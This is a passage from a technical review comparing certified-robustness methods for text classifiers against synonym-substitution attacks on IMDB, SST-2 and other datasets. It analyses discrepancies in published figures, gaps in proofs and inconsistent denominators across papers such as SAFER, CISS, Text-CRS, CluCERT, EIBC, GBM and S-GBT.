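As tested here, the guarantees of SAFER and CISS hold even if every word is swapped for a synonym. Other smoothing methods compute a radius for each text, which is how much the text can change without flipping the majority prediction. Their certified accuracy depends on the radius required.

Zeng and colleagues' RanMASK makes copies of a text with random words hidden behind a mask symbol, and the model classifies each copy from the remaining words. A changed word has no effect in copies that hide it, so the guarantee holds for any replacement, synonym or not. However, the masking leaves the model very little text to classify. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on AG News. With 40% of the words hidden, accuracy is 96.2% and the median certified radius is one word. With 90% hidden, accuracy falls to 91.1% and the radius rises to five words.

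Masking is harder to apply to sentiment in long reviews. The basic proof requires more than half of the masked copies to hide every changed word. If an attacker can change 33 words in a 229-word review, each copy can show at most four words.

Text-CRS works with synonyms and measures change in ranks. Replacing a word with its nearest synonym counts as one step, with its second nearest as two, and the steps add up over the text. Its random copies also favour close synonyms. For two labels and a majority of at least p, the radius is

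−(s/5) · ln(2(1 − p))

where s is the noise level. Zhang, Hong and colleagues used noise levels of 50, 100 and 250 and drew 100,000 copies per text. Even a unanimous vote then certifies at most about 89 steps at the lowest level and 444 at the highest. Replacing 33 words with their eighth-nearest synonyms takes 264 steps, so the lowest level could never certify such a change.

The tests used 500 IMDB reviews and two normally trained models, an LSTM with a clean accuracy of 86.17% and a BERT model with 91.52%. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

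| Method and model | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, LSTM | 77.8 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| Text-CRS, LSTM | 84.0 | 81.6 | 78.8 |
| SAFER, BERT | 86.4 | 82.8 | 75.8 |
| CISS, BERT | 84.8 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| Text-CRS, BERT | 89.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |

Zhang, Hong and colleagues do not give a radius for these figures, which may count any correctly classified text with a radius above zero. The figures are therefore not comparable with guarantees for full synonym sets, and the 89.6% does not mean that Text-CRS certifies more than SAFER or CISS did in their own papers. They also claim in the text that Text-CRS beats CISS in every setting, but CISS is 5.2 points ahead at high noise on IMDB.

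With Text-CRS, BERT leads LSTM by 5.6 points at low noise and by 2.0 at medium noise, and the two models tie at high noise. BERT's lead shrinks in the same way with SAFER. Noise strong enough for a large radius seems to remove most of the advantage of pretraining, probably because that advantage depends partly on exact wording and context. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so only the change between low and high noise is clear.

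### CluCERT and large language models

Wang, Jin and colleagues' method, CluCERT, applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5 through its public interface. It uses a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only the top ones. It then makes 1,000 copies with random synonyms, groups them by meaning and keeps only the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5 classifies each copy in that group, and the vote among these classifications gives a certified radius, measured in words.

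On SST-2, CluCERT's average radius was 1.58 words, compared with 1.24 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts. Without the grouping step, CluCERT still reached 1.51, so most of its lead comes from filling gaps with synonyms instead of masks. In separate attack tests with Vicuna, an open language model, clean accuracy on SST-2 was 91.0% with CluCERT and 84.2% with RanMASK. Wang, Jin and colleagues report no clean accuracy for the undefended model, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost to smoothing itself.

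These radii are also weaker than the certificates above. They apply to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text, and a swap there could alter which words the language model keeps. The proof also contains a factor γ for the worst-case instability of the predictions. Wang, Jin and colleagues replace it with the vote share on the original text, which is valid only under an independence assumption that they do not test.

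Another step in the proof seems not to match the method. It assumes that two texts give identical copies whenever random replacement covers every word that differs between them. This holds for masks, but the synonym drawn for "polite" may differ from the one drawn for "thoughtful". Without a repair to the proof, the CluCERT figures are estimates of robustness, not lower bounds.

### The cost of repeated evaluation

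Smoothing shifts much of the computation from training to inference. Ye and colleagues trained their IMDB model for 10 epochs, compared with 60 for the interval-bound baseline. Certifying one text takes 5,000 runs of the model with SAFER, about 30,000 with CISS and 100,000 with Text-CRS, whereas interval bounds take about as much computation as two runs. Ordinary predictions also need a vote across runs, although a smaller sample is often enough to find a clear majority.

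Zhao and colleagues report that certifying all 25,000 IMDB test reviews with CISS took about 12 hours on one graphics card. At the speed Jia and colleagues report for their CNN, interval proofs for the same number of reviews would take about two minutes. The 12-hour figure may be too low, because it implies about 17,000 BERT runs per second, which seems too fast for long reviews on a single card of that type.

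A smaller sample saves most of this time, and also saves money with commercial language models. With 300 noisy copies instead of 30,000, CISS certified 75.25% of the reviews, only 1.2 percentage points less. To achieve this, Zhao and colleagues raised the permitted error probability from 0.1% to 5% per text.

### A small certified network against BERT

TextCNN with EIBC word vectors has the highest interval-bound certified accuracy on IMDB, at 84.78%. This small network scores 8.3 points higher than BERT with CISS and 15.6 points higher than BERT with SAFER in the tests of Zhao and colleagues. However, Ye and colleagues report 87.35% for BERT with SAFER, using their own synonym table.

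Each paper also reports results for ordinary interval-bound training on a small CNN, which provide a common reference point. The figures are certified accuracies on IMDB, in percent.

| Method and model | Method | Interval-bound baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIBC with interval-bound training, TextCNN | 84.78 | 76.73 | 8.1 |
| SAFER, BERT, in Ye and colleagues | 87.35 | 79.74 | 7.6 |
| CISS, BERT | 76.45 | 68.60 | 7.9 |
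| SAFER, BERT, in Zhao and colleagues | 69.20 | 68.60 | 0.6 |

The baselines differ by up to 11 points even though they nominally use the same method. EIBC leads CISS by 8.3 points, but their baselines differ by 8.1, so differences in evaluation could explain almost all of the lead. Both methods improve on their own baselines by about the same amount.

The comparison shows that a model can reach certified accuracy near 85% on IMDB without pretraining, and that little of BERT's advantage on unmodified reviews has so far carried over to certified accuracy. It cannot show that small networks are inherently easier to make robust, because no experiment here uses the same synonym sets, test reviews and tuning for both kinds of model. The evidence is also mostly limited to sentiment in long reviews. The SAFER, CISS, Text-CRS and CluCERT papers report no results on SNLI, where a fine-tuned model's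 lead over the small networks is about 8 points.

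## Why published figures for the same method disagree

Published certified accuracies for interval-bound training of a CNN range from 67.83% to 79.74% on the IMDB test reviews. This 12-point spread is wider than the gain of about 8 points that the EIBC, SAFER and CISS papers each report over interval-bound training. Part of the spread comes from better training, and part from differences in the tests. Some recent papers also call a figure "certified" when it comes from an attack, or calculate it without the texts that the network misclassified before any words were substituted.

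### Three figures for interval-bound training

In a 2019 paper, Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with their CNN. Wang and colleagues cite that paper in their work on EIBC word vectors, but list 67.83% for the same method and network. They also report 76.73% for their own implementation on TextCNN.

| | 74.2 | 67.83 | 76.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | CNN, hidden size 100 | the same CNN | TextCNN, hidden size 200 |
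| Test reviews | 1,000 at random | not stated | not stated, probably all 25,000 |
| Language-model filter | yes, at test time | not stated | not stated |
| Limit on synonyms | Euclidean distance | cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Words kept in the reviews | 50,000-word list | not stated | all words with a public vector |
| Final weight of worst-case loss | 0.8 | not stated | 1.0 |
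| End of training | best version on development set | not stated | fixed schedule |

The 67.83% figure does not appear in the 2019 paper. Wang and colleagues list it in the same row as figures for YELP and SST-2, which Jia and colleagues did not test. Someone must therefore have rerun the method. It was most likely Wang and colleagues, using the original code, although they mark other rows as their own but not this one.

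The language-model filter is the most likely reason the figure is 6.4 points below 74.2%. On development reviews, the filter raised the certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN by about 6.5 points. Zhao and colleagues, who did not use the filter, measured 68.60% for the same kind of CNN. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is a guess because Wang and colleagues never mention a filter.

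The two figures certainly come from different sets of test reviews. The 74.2% was measured on 1,000 reviews, but 67.83% cannot come from a sample of that size, because a percentage of 1,000 reviews has at most one decimal place. Sampling explains little of the 6.4-point gap, though, because the standard error of the 74.2% is about 1.4 points.

The synonym limits may differ only in how the papers describe them. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.63. Bouri and Saoud, who also say they follow Jia and colleagues, give a distance limit of 0.5, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.875 and would allow fewer synonyms. Wang and colleagues say they used the same substitutions as Jia and colleagues. If they reused the published list, the limit makes no difference to their results.

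The increase from 67.83% to 76.73% is better documented. Wang and colleagues trained both networks with their own settings and got 76.00% with the CNN, so the larger network accounts for 0.7 of the 8.9 points. Keeping more words in the reviews adds another 0.6 on TextCNN. The remaining 7.6 points presumably come from tuning. Wang and colleagues dropped early stopping, lowered the learning rate gradually towards the end and raised the final weight of the worst-case loss to 1, but they did not test these changes one at a time. This breakdown is valid only if the 67.83% comes from the same reviews and synonyms.

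Two other differences could contribute. Jia and colleagues held back about a fifth of the training reviews for development, while Wang and colleagues describe no development set for IMDB and may have trained on all 25,000 reviews. Wang and colleagues also chose their schedule and settings by certified accuracy. If they measured it on the test reviews, 76.73% is slightly too high.

If the filter explanation is right, retuning gained about 9 points under equal conditions, and the reported figures of 74.2% and 76.73% differ by only 2.5 points because the 2019 test was easier. EIBC's 8.1-point gain over interval-bound training does not have this problem, because Wang and colleagues retuned the baseline as well.

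The highest figure, 79.74%, comes from Ye and colleagues, who used their own synonym table. It is therefore weak evidence of how their training compares with that of the other groups.

### CISS and the 2019 abstract

CISS, the smoothing method that adds noise after a small encoder, also has two published certified accuracies on IMDB. Zhao and colleagues report 76.45% in their main comparison, but Wang and colleagues attribute 75.25% to the same paper. The lower figure matches Zhao and colleagues' quicker test with 300 noisy copies per text. Wang and colleagues probably copied it from that test or from an earlier version of the paper. Using the lower figure increases EIBC's lead over CISS from 8.3 to 9.5 points.

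The two versions of Jia and colleagues' abstract give different IMDB baselines, which can cause similar confusion. The 41% in the ACL Anthology version is especially easy to misread because the paper's introduction gives the same figure for a normally trained network on SNLI.

### How growth bounds work

Bouri and Saoud take a different approach to robustness with the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM). They limit how fast a network's outputs can change instead of passing intervals through it. Each entry Mᵢⱼ of the matrix is an upper limit on the size of the derivative of output i with respect to input coordinate j, over all inputs the network may receive. If a substitution changes coordinate j by δⱼ, then output i changes by at most

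Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

In the earlier example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.3 gives 1.5 for "great". Its row of the matrix is (2, 1). Replacing "great" with "superb" changes the two coordinates by 0.4 and 0.6, so the output changes by at most 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and stays between 0.1 and 2.9. Replacing it with "fine" gives the same limits. IBP's interval ran from −0.3 to 1.5, and the true outputs are 1.5 for "great" and 0.1 for each synonym. The growth bound is exact at the lower end because it uses the position of each synonym instead of a box, but it is loose at the upper end because it doesn't account for whether a change raises or lowers the output.

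During training, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all entries of M to the ordinary loss:

(1 − β) × ordinary loss + β × sum of Mᵢⱼ

For a CNN, each entry is the largest absolute weight that a filter can apply to the coordinate, so the penalty mainly keeps filter weights small. It cut the sum of the entries from 10,475 to 4,010 for their IMDB CNN.

Bouri and colleagues extended the method in 2026 with S-GBT, which also limits the second derivatives, the rate at which the first derivatives change. With Tᵢⱼₖ as the limit for output i and coordinates j and k, their bound on the change in output i is

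Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

They describe the result as tighter certified robustness, but for any given network this bound is never tighter than GBM's. The first sum is already a valid bound, because M bounds the derivative at every input, and the second sum can only add to it. Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the actual derivatives at the original text, which can be much smaller than the worst-case values. Penalising T may still lead training to a better network, but that claim needs experimental evidence.

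### Neither paper reports certified accuracy

Bouri and Saoud write that GBM achieves "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points more than interval-bound training. These figures are based on the accuracy of LSTMs under the particle-swarm attack, where interval-bound training scores 67.6%. Bouri and colleagues also describe an accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, as certified, although it was measured under the same attack. Both papers define only two measures, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

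In principle, the formulas could provide certificates, but several parts of the proof are missing. The bounds apply to one layer, so a proof would have to extend them to the class scores and compare the result with the gap between those scores on each review. For an LSTM, Bouri and Saoud compute M only for the last step in each direction. A word swapped early in a review affects the last forward step through every step in between, so the bound would have to cover those steps too.

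With BERT the gap is larger. Bouri and Saoud keep BERT's weights fixed and use its outputs as the word vectors for the network they train. The growth bound limits how much a change in BERT's output affects this network, but not how much a synonym swap changes BERT's output, which is the problem that made interval bounds fail on BERT.

Bouri and Saoud's BERT results also conflict with the certified accuracies published for SAFER on IMDB. They found that SAFER's accuracy was 9.5% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces the most influential words first, whereas Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% and Zhao and colleagues 69.20%. The attack and the proofs must therefore have used different synonyms, reviews or voting procedures. Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings, which probably allow words outside SAFER's synonym table.

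### Does GBM avoid the accuracy cost?

At face value, GBM has no accuracy cost on IMDB. Its clean accuracy is 90.2% with a CNN, compared with 89.7% for normal training, and 89.6% with an LSTM, compared with 89.1%.

The half-point lead is weak evidence of an improvement. It is about twice the standard error on 25,000 reviews, but Bouri and Saoud took the results for the normally trained networks from Yang and colleagues, who may have used different settings. Such differences can easily change accuracy by half a point. Bouri and Saoud did train an unregularised CNN, but they used it to compare the entries of M, not as the baseline in their main results.

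A small loss of accuracy is still plausible, since a penalty on large weights often helps a network generalize to new texts. If the clean accuracies are correct, GBM loses far less than the 8 points lost with interval-bound training. Under the PWWS attack, the CNN scores about the same with either method, 76.3% with GBM and 75.9% with interval-bound training. But PWWS lowers accuracy by 13.9 points for GBM and 5.8 for interval-bound training, and no proof rules out a stronger attack on GBM.

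The particle-swarm results give reason to doubt that all the rows were tested the same way. In every IMDB row from Yang and colleagues, the particle-swarm and PWWS figures are within 2 points of each other. GBM's particle-swarm figure is 8.0 points higher than its PWWS figure for the CNN and 7.5 points higher for the LSTM. The penalty may work better against the particle-swarm attack, or Bouri and Saoud may have run a weaker version of that attack.

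GBM's results also depend strongly on the architecture. Bouri and Saoud applied it to S4, a recurrent network that updates its state with a linear map at each word. S4's accuracy was 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under the particle-swarm attack, far below that of the CNN and the LSTM.

### The denominator

S-GBT's clean accuracy for the IMDB CNN is 79.4%, but its accuracy under the particle-swarm attack is 92.3%. These figures look impossible at first, because accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy when both cover the same examples.

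The explanation is in the definition. Bouri and colleagues attack 1,000 reviews that the network classifies correctly and report the share that stays correct. Every review that the network misclassified from the start is missing from the count. To get attack accuracy over all reviews, multiply by clean accuracy:

0.794 × 92.3% = 73.3%

Bouri and colleagues print this result next to older ones, including interval-bound training with a clean accuracy of 81.7% and an attack accuracy of 75.9%. If that attack accuracy also leaves out misclassified reviews, the attack accuracy over all reviews is 0.817 × 75.9% = 62.0%. The table gives each attack accuracy as printed, followed by its value over all reviews if the printed figure covers only correctly classified ones. For S-GBT, the second value is correct.

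| IMDB network and training | Clean | PWWS | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, interval-bound | 81.7 | 75.9 / 62.0 | 75.9 / 62.0 |
| CNN, GBM | 90.2 | 76.3 / 68.8 | 84.3 / 76.0 |
| CNN, S-GBT | 79.4 | 80.3 / 63.8 | 92.3 / 73.3 |
| LSTM, interval-bound | 77.6 | 67.5 / 52.4 | 67.6 / 52.5 |
| LSTM, GBM | 89.6 | 76.8 / 68.8 | 84.3 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, S-GBT | 88.4 | 86.1 / 76.1 | 92.4 / 81.7 |

The 75.9% for interval-bound training is almost certainly accuracy under attack on all the sampled reviews, including those the network misclassified before the attack. Bouri and Saoud print the same figure and describe the sample as 1,000 random test reviews, without saying that the network had to classify them correctly. The figure is also consistent with Jia and colleagues' CNN, which had 81% clean accuracy and 75.0% under attack, so it kept about 93% of its correct answers. The network that Yang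 and colleagues tested also kept 93% if the 75.9% covers all reviews, but only 76% if it covers just the correctly classified ones. In the second case, its accuracy under attack would be 62.0%, which is lower than the share of reviews that other groups certified for the same method.

With all reviews counted, S-GBT's CNN is less robust than the interval-bound one. It scores 63.8% under PWWS, 12 points lower, and 73.3% under the particle-swarm attack, 2.6 points lower. It also loses 10.3 points of clean accuracy relative to normal training, compared with 8.0 for interval-bound training. Bouri and colleagues changed the CNN's activation function from ReLU to tanh because the second derivative of ReLU is zero almost everywhere. Some of the drop from GBM's 90.2% may therefore come from the change of activation rather than the penalty.

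The LSTM does much better with S-GBT, losing only 0.7 points of clean accuracy. Its accuracy under PWWS is 76.1%, which is 8.6 points above interval-bound training and 1.9 points above ASCC, the adversarial method with the best LSTM result in the older rows.

The largest gain that Bouri and colleagues claim also depends on the denominator. For the CNN on Yahoo! Answers, they report accuracy under attack of 90.7% for S-GBT and 67.3% for GBM, a lead of 23.4 points. But S-GBT classifies only 63.3% of the clean texts correctly, and 90.7% of those is 57.4% of all texts. If GBM's 67.3% covers all texts, as Bouri and Saoud's description implies, S-GBT trails GBM by 9.9 points.

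Some of S-GBT's figures also disagree within the paper. The main results give the LSTM 86.1% under PWWS, but the best LSTM in the search for settings reached only 82.0%. In that search, 86.1% is the best CNN result, so the two networks may have been mixed up. For the CNN, Bouri and colleagues report a gain of 5.7 points over GBM, although S-GBT's 80.3% is only 4.0 points above GBM's 76.3%. A CNN figure of 82.0% would match the reported gain, but it would raise the CNN's accuracy over all reviews only to 65.1%, still far below that of interval-bound training.

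### A checklist for comparing two results

Two accuracies are comparable only if the papers agree on the points below or the effect of any difference is known. The examples show how much each point can matter.

| What to check | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and size of the synonym sets, and any filter | The language-model filter raises certified accuracy on IMDB by about 6.5 points. |
| Perturbation budget, or none | An IMDB LSTM trained for two swaps has 86.3% clean accuracy, and one trained for swaps of every word has 76.8%. |
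| Which SNLI sentence may change | Jia and colleagues let the attacker change only the hypothesis. Changing the premise too would allow many more variants. |
| Dataset version and split | SST-2 has 6,920 or about 67,000 training examples, and papers test on either 1,821 test sentences or 872 development sentences. |
| Words removed from the text | Keeping more words raised Wang and colleagues' certified accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points, depending on the training method. |
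| Deterministic proof, statistical proof or attack | An IBP certificate has no sampling error, whereas CISS allowed a 0.1% chance of error per text in one test and 5% in another. |
| Denominator | S-GBT's 92.3% covers correctly classified reviews only and is 73.3% over all reviews. |

Robustness figures based on different synonym sets can't be compared directly. On IMDB, EIBC with interval-bound training has a certified accuracy of 84.78%, while GBM's CNN has an accuracy of 76.3% under the PWWS attack. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so together they would prove EIBC's network more robust if both covered the same substitutions. But EIBC's proof covers neighbours in a word-vector space, and PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet. An attacker using WordNet might therefore change the network's predictions on reviews that EIBC certifies, so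 the two figures do not establish which network would better withstand that attacker.
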